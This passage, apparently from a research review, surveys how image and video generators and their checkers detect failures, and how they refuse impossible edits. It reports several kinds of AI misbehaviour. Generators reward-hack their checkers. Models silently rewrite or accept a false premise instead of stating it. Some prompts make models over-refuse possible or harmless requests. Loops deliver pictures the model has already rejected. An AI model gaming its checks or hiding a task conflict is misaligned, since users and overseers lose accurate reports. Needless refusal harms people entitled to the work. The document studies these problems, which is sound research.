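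False alarms matter more as generators improve. Suppose a service makes 1,000 pictures and 4% have a serious defect, which is GPT-Image-2's rate of severe structural damage. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag 33 of the 40 defective pictures and about 65 of the 960 sound ones, so about two in three flags would be wrong. That share could be higher in practice, because the false-alarm rate was measured on real photographs, and Claude's results suggest that judges wrongly flag generated scenes more often. Judges released since early 2026 may do better.

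### Judging whether a picture follows the prompt

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a wider range of errors. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 failure modes, including wrong colours, wrong counts and impossible physics. People then labelled 3,750 images from five open generators that are now old.

FineGRAIN usually hides the prompt from the judge. If the prompt asks for three dogs, a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", the judge answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that judges given the prompt were more likely to rate the image as matching it.

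FineGRAIN agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time on average. VQAScore, an earlier method that estimates how likely a picture is to match its prompt, agreed 57.7% of the time. One prompt asked for a person hitting a drum with sand on it, which should make the sand fly up. FineGRAIN correctly passed only the picture that showed this, while VQAScore gave higher scores to two pictures that didn't.

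Agreement varied greatly by failure mode, but much of the variation reflects how often the generators failed. FineGRAIN came close to human performance on counting and long text, but every generator scored 0% on both, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been perfect. VQAScore did best on assigning colours to objects, at 84%, but people passed 84% of those images, so always answering "passed" would have done as well.

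The overall figures need the same comparison. People judged about 67% of all the images to be failures, so always answering "failed" would agree with them 67% of the time. FineGRAIN's 67.4% comes from a subset of prompts on which some generators succeeded and others failed, where that rule would do worse. In a separate comparison covering all the failure modes, three judge models agreed with people 74% to 77% of the time, slightly better than the rule.

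FineGRAIN was wrong more than half the time on surreal scenes, where even the human labels are partly subjective. The judges also often missed distorted bodies and sometimes described them as optical illusions.

### A calibrator built for language models

A calibrator can help when a judge gives an answer without a reliable measure of confidence. Pinocchio, a small model released in September 2026, takes a question, another model's answer and any accompanying image, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Hayes, Pal and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 answers from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 (*Pinocchio*, 2026). More than half of the answers were about images, but none of the training involved judging generated images.

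They then tried it on the 3,750 FineGRAIN images, asking "Does this image accurately depict" followed by the prompt. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.736. They then trained it on images from four of the generators and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each generator, and the average AUROC rose to 0.953.

Part of this accuracy could come from recognising hard prompts. A simple rule can rank the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large without using the pictures, based only on the other four generators' success rates for each failure mode. From the published rates, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.77, which is higher than Pinocchio's score before adaptation.

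The adapted version did much better than 0.77, but it may have learned which prompts are hard, because all five generators received the same ones. The researchers held out each generator in turn but don't mention holding out prompts, so the 0.953 is good evidence that the calibrator works on a new generator given familiar prompts, and weaker evidence that it works on new prompts. In Pinocchio's original setting of answers to questions, AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.726 when the test compared only answers to the same question, so that recognising hard questions couldn't help.

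The image test also measured only ranking, so it doesn't show whether Pinocchio's probabilities are accurate for generated pictures. Hayes and colleagues warn that the probabilities may be inaccurate on new kinds of data. They used 100 labelled examples to adjust the probabilities for language models that Pinocchio had not encountered in training, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 26 percentage points to between 6 and 8. The same adjustment might work for pictures, but it would require labelled examples.

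### When a generator trains against its checker

Checkers become less reliable when a service uses them to choose pictures or train the generator. Suppose a checker's score is the picture's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ pictures raises the average quality and the average error by

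$$\Delta Q = \frac{a_N\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}, \qquad \Delta E = \frac{a_N\,\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

where $a_N$ grows slowly with $N$ and is about 1.5 for ten pictures. If quality and error vary equally, half of the rise in the score is error. The chosen picture is still better on average, just not by as much as the score suggests.

Training a generator to raise a checker's score can do more damage, because the generator can learn to make new kinds of pictures, including ones that the checker greatly overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one training run in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 preference score kept rising after about step 160, while the pictures became severely over-saturated. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that training to raise its preference score added people nobody had asked for and pushed pictures towards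 an anime style.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for several kinds of checker. They trained copies of Janus-Pro, an open generator, against an object detector, a judge model or a preference score called HPS. Each copy improved on the score it was trained on, but the HPS copy got worse at including the right objects, and the detector and judge copies got worse on measures of visual quality. All the copies often produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies.

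Hong and colleagues then tested the checkers on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture free of visible defects and one with a visible defect. HPS scored the defect-free picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and the judge in 149. Training a generator to raise such scores therefore does little to discourage these defects.

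They also built a defect checker from about 200 example images, and it picked the defect-free image in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the HPS training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A better checker can therefore reduce the problem, but a generator could eventually learn to exploit that checker's mistakes too.

When a generator is trained using a checker, the failures that remain will tend to be ones that the checker passes. To catch them, a service should keep at least one other checker out of training.

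### Are counting and spelling checks harder to exploit?

A common reply is that narrow checks with definite answers are harder to exploit. An over-saturated picture may score well for beauty, but it still has to contain four cups to pass a check that counts them.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides good evidence for this. It studies a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained against GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check objects, colours, counts and positions. On prompts absent from the training data, the share of pictures with the right count rose from 55% to 94%, and the share with the right spatial relation from 16% to 94%. GenEval's counting prompts ask for only two to four objects, so the counting result doesn't show that the model could draw twelve cups.

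However, the detector rejected all 32 of the original model's attempts at "a purple bear" because the model drew purple toys, which the detector classed as teddy bears. When trained without the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the generator learned to draw bears the detector accepted, all in one pale style. The same detector also graded the final results, so some of the measured gain may come from matching how it classifies objects.

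In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replace the learned detector with ordinary programs that check the pixels. Their prompts describe coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. The program for "left of", for example, compares the average positions of two groups of shapes. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against these checks raised its share of fully correct pictures from 2.8% to 28.3%. It also improved counting and positioning on ordinary prompts, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy the programs.

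Even when a program is exact, a model can exploit partial credit by meeting the easy requirements and ignoring the rest. Li and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. The method also works only where a short program can recognise the objects, which rules out fingers and most real scenes.

A narrow check also misses errors outside the property it measures. The copy of Janus-Pro trained on an object detector got better at including the requested objects, but the objects became distorted. A spelling check that looks only for the required words would pass a poster with extra gibberish beside them. This evidence suggests that narrow checks are harder to exploit on the property they measure, but that a service needs several of them, plus a check on the whole picture.

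Using the detector to select pictures may provide most of the benefit of retraining. Zhang and Liu found that, for skills other than spatial relations, choosing the best of eight pictures from the original model recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training. For spatial relations, even 128 attempts with the original model didn't match one attempt with the trained model.

### A checked generator is no more self-aware

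A separate checker leaves the generator unchanged, so any warning comes from the system as a whole rather than from the generator itself. Training against a checker changes the generator, but it teaches it to make fewer errors rather than to recognise them. This training may also make some warning signs harder to detect. Zhang and Liu argue that it steers many seeds towards the same successful image, which would make the pictures for a prompt less varied. Their GenEval-trained model still draws "a brown orange" as an orange-coloured fruit on every seed, so a method that treats variation between seeds as a sign of uncertainty would probably miss the error.

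## Do models decline requests they cannot fulfil?

Unified models should be the best candidates for self-knowledge, because they can read the request, inspect their own draft and write a warning or a refusal. But even when the whole model shares one set of weights, the part that reads may lack the information it needs about what the part that draws can do to give a useful warning.

### Knowing the answer without being able to draw it

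*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. One question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. An AI judge marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

BAGEL, an open unified model from ByteDance, answered 88% of world-knowledge questions correctly in words, 58.5% in pictures and 52% in both. By these figures, it drew the right picture for 59% of the questions it answered correctly in words and 53% of those it got wrong. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the two corresponding shares were almost equal. A correct written answer therefore seems to be a poor predictor of a correct picture, though the comparison is rough because both models got few of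 these questions wrong in words.

Some questions are simply harder than others, so Wang and colleagues also fitted a model that separates ability from difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Each model has one ability $\theta$ for words and another for pictures, and $\beta$ is the difficulty of the task. The resulting gap score, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 51 for GPT-Image-1 to 89 for OmniGen2, an open model. In a further experiment, models were trained on new or changed facts using only one form of answer. Their answers in the other form often didn't change and tended to keep outdated facts.

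*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar split in image editors that use a language model as their text encoder. Used as chatbots, four of these encoders answered 86% to 97% of factual questions and 83% to 100% of arithmetic ones. But the editors drew the right answer only if another model first put it into the prompt. LongCat-Image-Edit drew none of the answers from the original prompts and 20.4% after a language model rewrote them. When the researchers deleted the answers from the rewritten prompts, the score fell to zero. SenseNova, a unified model, got 96.0% right when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing.

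*A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which a model interprets its own pictures. The model describes a picture, draws a new one from the description alone, and then uses the new picture to answer questions about the original. It keeps no memory between steps. BAGEL's average accuracy was 74% with the original pictures and 53% with its own. The accuracy of UniWorld-V1, another open model, fell from 81% to 29% on questions about text in images.

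Some loss is inevitable because a description leaves things out, but drawing seems to be the weaker step. On a subset of the text questions, replacing the drawing step raised the six models' scores by 12 to 39 points, while replacing the understanding step changed them by about three points at most. A model that understands better than it draws could catch some of its own mistakes. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) finds that a unified model more often rejects a picture it has just made when the task is harder. Rejections should increase with difficulty if they are a useful sign of failure, although hard tasks can also make the model's judgments less reliable.

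### Draw-or-Decline

Recognising an impossible request should be easier than predicting a failed drawing, because the model only needs to compare the instruction with the image. Shi and colleagues tested this with Draw-or-Decline, a set of 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests, each with one possible and one impossible request. There are 150 pairs in each of seven categories: materials, objects in a medium such as water, motion, pose, spatial arrangement, change over time, and mazes.

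In the first six categories, both requests in a pair use the same picture. One impossible request is to coat the rear spoiler of a car that has no spoiler. Adding one first would break the rule that the rest of the picture must stay the same. In the maze pairs, both mazes come with the same instruction, so the wording can't reveal which one is impossible. The impossible maze has one extra wall that blocks the only path.

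Some of these requests are impossible only on a strict reading. A person who typed the spoiler request, for example, might be happy to get a new spoiler. Shi and colleagues tried to exclude requests with another reasonable interpretation. They required two AI models to classify each request as impossible, and three human reviewers then replaced only four requests. The mazes don't have this problem, because a program checked whether a path existed.

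One study tested eight open unified models, with and without a reminder that they could decline. An AI judge scored the responses and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 98.5% of refusals and 97.0% of edits in balanced samples.

| Model | Possible edits completed | Impossible edits declined | Impossible edits declined, with reminder | Possible edits declined, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
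| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0% | 0.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| UniReason | 52.8% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| BAGEL | 36.8% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-U | 32.0% | 0.2% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0% | 1.7% | 57.5% | 35.6% |

Without the reminder, the models almost never declined, however well they could edit. UniREdit-BAGEL, the best editor, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and declined 0.4% of the impossible ones (about four of 1,050). It solved half of the open mazes and declined none of the blocked ones. These figures count written refusals as declining even when an image followed.

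### What the models wrote before drawing

To find out why the models kept drawing, annotators read the reasoning of five of them on every impossible request. They found four patterns, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with the request to dry out the third pond in a picture of only one:

- *Refusal*: the reasoning concludes that there is no third pond, so the edit is impossible.
- *Acknowledge then comply*: it mentions that the pond is missing but plans an edit anyway, often by adding ponds.
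- *Premise rewriting*: it quietly changes the task, for example to drying out the only pond.
- *Premise acceptance*: it plans the edit as if there were three ponds.

Each model either rewrote or accepted the premise in at least 96.8% of its responses. BAGEL and Uni-CoT usually accepted it without checking the picture. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described the picture, but in about half of their responses they described things that weren't there. SenseNova-U1.0 most often rewrote the task. In 48% of its responses, it silently dropped the part of the instruction it couldn't satisfy and edited something else.

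Models therefore rarely write about the blocking wall and then draw straight through it. No model acknowledged the problem and then complied in more than 2.9% of responses. In nearly all the other responses, the model never stated the conflict, so it had no written warning to act on. The models' internal states might still contain a readable signal that the request is impossible, but the annotators worked only from the written reasoning, and finding such a signal would require a probe.

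### Telling the model it may decline

The simplest remedy is to remind the model to decline impossible requests, which Shi and colleagues did by adding a sentence to every request. The sentence told the model that if no solution existed, it should say so and briefly explain why. All eight models then declined more of the impossible edits, but most of the large increases came with many refusals of possible edits. BAGEL declined 55.0% of impossible edits and 28.9% of possible ones, so it was only about twice as likely to decline an impossible edit as a possible one. BAGEL-Canvas declined possible edits more often than impossible ones.

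By contrast, UniREdit-BAGEL with the reminder declined 5.2% of impossible edits and 0.1% of possible ones, so its refusals were rare but nearly always right. All eight models completed fewer possible edits with the reminder, although the drop was only 0.1 points for UniREdit-BAGEL and SenseNova-U1.0. Most real requests are presumably possible, so false refusals at BAGEL's rate would far outnumber correct ones.

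### Using a separate model to read the request

Shi and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two models. A vision-language model reasons about the picture and the request, then writes a new instruction. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image editor, carries out that instruction without receiving the original request.

Three of the four vision-language models recognised far more impossible requests than any unified model did without a reminder. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, identified 38.6% of them, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B identified 53.9%. But the system had no way to stop after recognising an impossible request, so the editor produced a picture anyway. The four pairings of a vision-language model with an editor completed 56.7% to 67.1% of the possible edits, all slightly fewer than UniREdit-BAGEL did.

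With the reminder, the vision-language model could also stop the editor. The largest model then declined 83.6% of impossible requests, but it also declined 27.8% of possible ones, and its editing success fell to 48.9%.

Without the reminder, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly described only about 1% of possible requests as impossible. A service could have another program read the model's reasoning and stop the editor whenever it finds a statement that the request is impossible. This might prevent about half of the impossible edits with few false refusals. A service's results could be worse, because the judge that identified these statements also had the correct answers, which a service would not have.

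### Training on matched pairs

The most successful remedy was to teach a unified model when to decline. VisTA, the training method Shi and colleagues propose, uses 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests. For every request, the model learns to write its reasoning first. If the request is possible, it then learns to draw the edit. If not, it learns to explain which requirement it can't meet, write a marker that signals a refusal, and stop. Apart from averaging, the loss for each example is

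$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{text}} + F\,\ell_{\text{image}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{text}}$ measures errors in the written response and $\ell_{\text{image}}$ measures errors in the picture. $F$ is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one, so the model learns only from errors in the written response when a request is impossible.

They applied this to UniREdit-BAGEL, using about 58 GPU-hours, to produce VisTA-BAGEL. Without any reminder, VisTA-BAGEL declined 93.0% of impossible edits and only 0.8% of possible ones. It also completed 74.3% of possible edits, up from 68.4%. A second copy, trained only on the possible requests, completed 72.0% of possible edits but declined just 0.3% of impossible ones. The refusals therefore came from training on impossible requests, which did not make the model worse at possible edits.

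VisTA-BAGEL seems to have learned to check the picture, not just to recognise suspicious wording. It declined 96.0% of the blocked mazes and solved 88.0% of the open ones, although both came with the same instruction. Its written reason was also correct in 91.8% of all responses to impossible requests. When generic refusals replaced the specific explanations in the training data, the model declined only 41.3% of blocked mazes.

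The ability also carried over to a new category. A version trained without mazes declined 94.0% of blocked mazes but solved only 48.0% of open ones, so recognising that a maze has no solution is evidently a separate skill from drawing a solution.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers built the training and test sets in much the same way, using the same two AI models to write the impossible requests. Users may make quite different impossible requests, and the refusal rate on those could be lower. The researchers also trained each version only once.

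### Possible requests that the model can't draw

These results don't show that a model can predict its own mistakes. VisTA-BAGEL had learned to recognise requests that no model could fulfil, but not those that were too hard for it. It failed on 25.7% of the edits that were possible and declined only 0.8%, so it didn't decline in about 97% of those failures.

Drawing exactly twenty jugs belongs to the second group. Draw-or-Decline would class the request as possible even for a model that almost never gets the count right. The scoring rules also credit a refusal only if the stated reason is that the task has no solution, not that the model is unable to do it.

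A model can decline a request for lack of skill only if it has an estimate of its own success rate. No published test seems to have checked whether an image generator will decline a valid request for this reason. The closest work, *ToolMem* (2025), gives a separate language-model agent a written memory of how a generator performed on earlier prompts. The agent uses this memory to predict what the generator will draw for a new prompt. These predictions could help the agent choose a suitable generator, but they don't give the generator an estimate of its own success rate.

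*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) studies prompts for which a generator lacks the knowledge it needs. It defines a "knowledge boundary" between what the generator can draw from training alone and what it can draw only with reference material. This boundary differs between generators and shifts with further training. A separate reasoning model learns when to search for pictures and text to help the generator. Searching can sensibly supply missing facts, but it may not help a generator that can't count to twenty.

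A direct test would generate many pictures for each prompt, measure how often they were correct, and check whether the model declines or gives a warning more often on the prompts it usually gets wrong. Training on matched pairs might work here too, with prompts labelled by their success rates. But those labels would go out of date whenever the generator changed, unlike labels for blocked mazes, which are impossible for every model.

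### Refusals that concern policy

Image products already decline many requests, but usually because of what the picture would show. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the generator. A separate safety model then checks the inputs and the finished picture. In tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the version that blocked more often blocked 21.9% of requests. Another 1.09% produced forbidden pictures, and the rest produced acceptable ones.

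The system can therefore withhold a finished image, but not because it shows nineteen jugs when the prompt asked for twenty. A policy refusal also does not indicate whether the generator could have drawn the picture.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of 5,493 requests in a test of stereotypes. The share was 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for prompts about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of the same requests. The images Nano Banana 2 did return matched their prompts 98.2% of the time, so a lack of drawing skill probably does not explain most of the missing ones.

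However, some of the missing pictures may not be policy refusals. One prompt that never produced an image asked for a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order". Dai and colleagues suspect that requests to describe a social group trigger refusals. But "described" might also lead the model to answer in text, as it sometimes did in Google's interactive version. A service that returns no image should give the reason, because the user can't otherwise tell whether to rephrase the request, try again or use another model.

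Policy refusals also show how hard it is to decline only the right requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested older generators on harmless prompts that might look risky. DALL·E 3's web version refused 88% of those about individual privacy, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused none. Across models and categories, safer responses to harmful prompts tended to come with more refusals of harmless ones (rank correlation 0.90). The reminder in Draw-or-Decline produced a similar trade-off for BAGEL.

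### Products that revise their own drafts

Some current products make and revise drafts before showing the user a picture. According to Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, its Gemini 3 image models generate up to two interim images "to test composition and logic". The last image made in this process is the final output. Developers can view the drafts and the reasoning, and on some models they can choose how much reasoning to use.

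Google does not document how the model determines whether a draft is good enough, or what happens if none is. The guide describes no confidence score and no option to withhold a picture that fails the model's own check. In it, Google tells users "Don't expect a perfect image on the first try" and warns that the model won't always produce the number of images requested.

OpenAI says the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds reasoning, web search and other tools to image generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that only paying users get the extended version. Working out the answer before drawing should prevent some errors, as it did for SenseNova, but that doesn't mean the product can detect errors that remain in the finished picture.

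*MODUS* (2026) describes a unified research model that makes several pictures, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and returns the picture in which it locates them with the most confidence. The researchers observed that this confidence often reflects whether the objects are present, and sometimes whether their number is roughly right. But this method always returns a picture, even if all of them are wrong.

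*IMUG-Bench* (2026) tests a loop in which the model judges its own picture, describes what is wrong and draws it again. If no picture passes within a fixed number of rounds, the system outputs the latest one, so the user can receive a picture that the model has just rejected. The model has already described the apparent faults, so the system could pass that description on as a warning with very little extra work.

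## Can video generators predict their failures?

A video generator can make every mistake an image generator makes, plus others that no single frame reveals. It can show events in the wrong order, lose an object after something passes in front of it, or show motion that is physically impossible. If the prompt asks for a wave to reach a sandcastle, every frame can look fine even though the wave never arrives.

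Retrying also takes much longer for video than for images. Kwon and colleagues measured 217 seconds to generate a 49-frame clip with CogVideoX-5B, an open model. The larger Wan2.1-14B took 67 seconds for each denoising step of an 81-frame clip, or nearly an hour for 50 steps. An early warning could therefore save far more time, but a method that needs many extra runs quickly becomes impractical.

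### A hundred videos for one prompt

Mei and colleagues built S-QUBED to separate vagueness in the prompt (aleatoric uncertainty) from the model's missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). It needs only the prompt and the finished videos. First, a language model writes ten versions of the prompt with more detail, and a text encoder turns each version into a vector. S-QUBED measures vagueness by how much the vectors' directions differ, and they differ more for "a cat doing something" than for "a cat napping".

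The video model then makes ten videos from each detailed version of the prompt. S-QUBED measures the spread within each group of ten and averages the results. Since the videos in a group share one detailed prompt, this spread should mostly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

For both measurements, S-QUBED fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions:

$$f(x) = C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\top}x}, \qquad h = -\ln C(\kappa) - \kappa A(\kappa)$$

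Here $x$ is a unit vector, $\mu$ is the average direction, $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $A(\kappa)$ is the average value of $\mu^{\top}x$. The entropy $h$ falls as the vectors cluster more tightly. The vagueness score depends only on the language model and the prompt, so it would be the same for any video model.

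The rank correlation that Mei and colleagues use to test calibration is Kendall's, which compares every pair of prompts:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ counts the pairs of prompts in which the one with higher uncertainty has more accurate videos, and $D$ counts the pairs in which it has less accurate videos. A perfect warning score would give −1. Accuracy here is the average CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real video that the caption came from.

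S-QUBED was tested on Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from Nvidia, using captions from two datasets. Total uncertainty correlated negatively with accuracy on both, at the 99% confidence level on Panda-70M but only 89.9% on VidGen-1M, short of the usual 95%. Each kind of uncertainty was also tested on prompts where the other was low. For missing knowledge, the confidence level of the negative correlation was 98.3% on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M, and for vagueness it was 94.5% and 92.3%.

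These levels show how unlikely a correlation is to be due to chance, not how useful it is. With 200 prompts, for example, a correlation of −0.12 would reach the 99% level, even though the more uncertain prompt in a pair would have the worse videos only 56% of the time.

The accuracy measure is a bigger problem. If the real video behind "a cat doing something" shows a cat licking its paws, a generated video of a cat jumping gets a low score even though it satisfies the prompt. Mei and colleagues also chose CLIP from four candidate measures because, in a trial with ten prompts, only its scores clearly fell as the prompts became vaguer. The result for vagueness is therefore partly circular and is weak evidence about failures, while the result for missing knowledge is more relevant.

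Generating the 100 videos for one prompt would take six hours at CogVideoX-5B's speed. Mei and colleagues left out Google's Veo 3 partly because it allowed only 5 to 20 videos a month, so one prompt would have taken at least five months.

### The wave that never arrives

*When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) proposes a score called demand, which takes much less compute. One of the paper's prompts asks for a wave to rush in and flatten a tall sandcastle on a beach. Mochi, an open model, produced a good video of a beach and a castle, but the castle was still standing in the last frame. The prompt "A tall sandcastle standing on a beach" produced much the same video. Kang and Zwicker argue that failed videos are often good videos of an easier prompt like this one, which they call the default prompt.

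Demand measures how strongly the model reacts to the part that the default prompt leaves out. At each step in the first quarter of denoising, the network predicts the noise in the same unfinished video three times: with the full prompt, with the default prompt and with no text. The score is

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert \epsilon_t^{\text{full}} - \epsilon_t^{\text{default}} \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon_t^{\text{full}} - \epsilon_t^{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

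where $\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps used. The top of the fraction is the change caused by adding the wave, and the bottom is the change caused by the whole text. If the whole text changes the prediction by 10 units and adding the wave changes it by 2, demand is 0.2. A value near zero means that the wave has almost no influence. The score doesn't show whether a change moves the video towards the request or away from it.

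Kang and Zwicker used 1,200 prompts written to provoke failures. An AI judge labelled the videos. A third of the prompts ruled something out, a third combined things that rarely occur together, and a third required an event late in the clip. The first three columns of numbers give the correlation between demand and failure. The last column gives the AUROC of predictors that used only the text of the rare-combination prompts.

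| Model | Negations | Rare combinations | Late events | Text only, rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi | +0.09 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| HunyuanVideo | +0.29 | −0.35 | −0.27 | 0.71 |
| CogVideoX | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

Failed negations had higher demand than successful ones, probably because a prompt such as "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" affects the model strongly but makes vehicles more likely. Failed rare combinations, such as a snowy beach, and failed late events had lower demand than successful ones, because the difficult part of the prompt has little effect on the model. A service would therefore have to treat high demand as a warning for negations and low demand as a warning for rare combinations and late events.

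The correlations are also small. For rare combinations, the text-only predictors were near chance on two of the three models. They improved when they were also given the kind of combination in each prompt, such as a strange location or an odd size. Adding demand to the improved predictors raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.63 on Mochi, from 0.75 to 0.78 on HunyuanVideo and from 0.69 to 0.74 on CogVideoX. Kang and Zwicker describe demand as a guide to what to try after a failure, not as a way to detect one.

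Demand is especially unsuited to choosing between seeds because it stays nearly the same for a prompt when the seed changes, while the outcome often changes. In repeated runs on Mochi, only 60% to 64% of late-event prompts got the same verdict on all three seeds. Demand measured on HunyuanVideo also predicted Mochi's failures about as well as Mochi's own demand did (an AUROC of 0.58 for both). Demand therefore seems to reflect what makes a prompt hard for several models more than the limits of one particular model.

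Demand is more useful for choosing a repair. A common remedy is to raise the guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without text. On Mochi, this repaired 65% of failed rare combinations with demand of at least 0.59, and 39% of those with lower demand. A new seed alone repaired about a third. For negations, the higher scale repaired 17% of failures, while a new seed repaired 25%. The higher scale made no significant difference for late events, probably because it strengthens the text's influence equally in every frame and can't make an event happen at a particular time.

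Even this rule may not hold for other models. On CogVideoX, raising the scale increased the failure rate for rare combinations from 52% to 72%.

### Looking at the video before it is finished

Kwon and colleagues instead inspect a rough preview of the video at each early step. CogVideoX's own decoder takes about four seconds to turn an unfinished latent into a video, almost as long as a denoising step, so they replace it with a tiny network of 59,000 parameters that makes a rougher preview in a fiftieth of a second. ViCLIP, a separate model, then takes equally little time to score how well the preview matches the prompt.

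The system tracks this score from step 8 and usually decides by step 10 or 11 of 50. It predicts failure if the expected final score is below 0.22, a threshold based on the scores of real videos and judgments from 26 people. In the main test, it flagged 41% of 946 prompts on CogVideoX-5B and 46% on the small Wan2.1-1.3B.

When the system predicts a failure, it first generates a single frame from the same prompt, which takes about ten seconds on CogVideoX. If the frame matches the prompt clearly better than the video preview does, the system restarts the video and blends the frame into the first steps. If not, a vision-language model rewrites the prompt based on the failed preview. If the new run also looks bad, the system tries the single-frame method once more and delivers the resulting video regardless of its quality.

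The table compares this approach with simpler ones by overall score on VBench, a standard set of video tests. Extra time is an average over all prompts.

| Approach | CogVideoX-5B score | Extra time | Wan2.1-1.3B score | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the first video | 0.778 | 0% | 0.789 | 0% |
| Make three videos and keep the best | 0.787 | 200% | 0.796 | 200% |
| Check the finished video and retry failures | 0.793 | 44% | 0.815 | 51% |
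| Check early previews and intervene | 0.800 | 17% | 0.805 | 20% |
| Rewrite every prompt first | 0.787 | 4% | 0.815 | 12% |
| Rewrite every prompt and check early previews | 0.813 | 19% | 0.820 | 25% |

Early checks clearly help on CogVideoX. On Wan2.1-1.3B, rewriting every prompt in advance gave better results in less time, without predicting any failures. Adding early checks to the rewriting raised the score by only 0.005 and doubled the extra time. On the much slower Wan2.1-14B, early checks raised the score from 0.812 to 0.819 for an estimated 8% more time.

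To test the predictions, Kwon and colleagues let the flagged runs finish without intervening. These videos ended with much lower ViCLIP scores than the others, but this mainly shows that an early ViCLIP score predicts a late one. VideoScore2, a separately trained evaluator, provides a more independent check. On its scale from 1 to 5, the flagged CogVideoX videos averaged 3.55 for matching the prompt. The overall average was 3.82, so the unflagged videos must have averaged about 4.0.

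The difference in physical consistency was much smaller, with flagged videos scoring 3.56 and the rest about 3.73. On Wan2.1-1.3B, the scores were 3.49 and about 3.58. The check is therefore better at detecting videos that show the wrong thing than videos with the wrong motion. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that current fast scorers miss subtle motion faults and compositional errors.

Interventions can also make videos more static. The share of Wan2.1-1.3B clips with substantial motion fell from 54% to 40%, mostly because of the rewritten prompts.

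### Confidence maps for robots

Some video models, called world models, predict what a robot's camera will see if the robot makes certain movements. If a model predicts an object that isn't there, a robot that plans with that prediction may make the wrong move. The sandcastle prompt has no single correct video, but a world model's prediction can be compared with a recording of the real movement, so its errors are easier to define.

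*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, which uses such recordings to train a probe alongside a world model. The probe takes as input the robot's actions and features from the model's second-to-last layer. For every number in the video's latent, it estimates the probability $q$ that the error is within a chosen tolerance.

One version of C3 trains the probe with the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the number is within the tolerance and 0 if it isn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

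$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $q = p$, so exaggerating confidence in either direction only makes the expected score worse.

C3 turns the probabilities into a coloured map over the video, with red for uncertain areas. In one clip, a robot reaches for a pot and a green object appears from nowhere in its gripper, then changes shape and colour. The map marks the object in red. This is close to a report from the model itself, since the map comes with the video. But the map doesn't change the video, which still shows the object.

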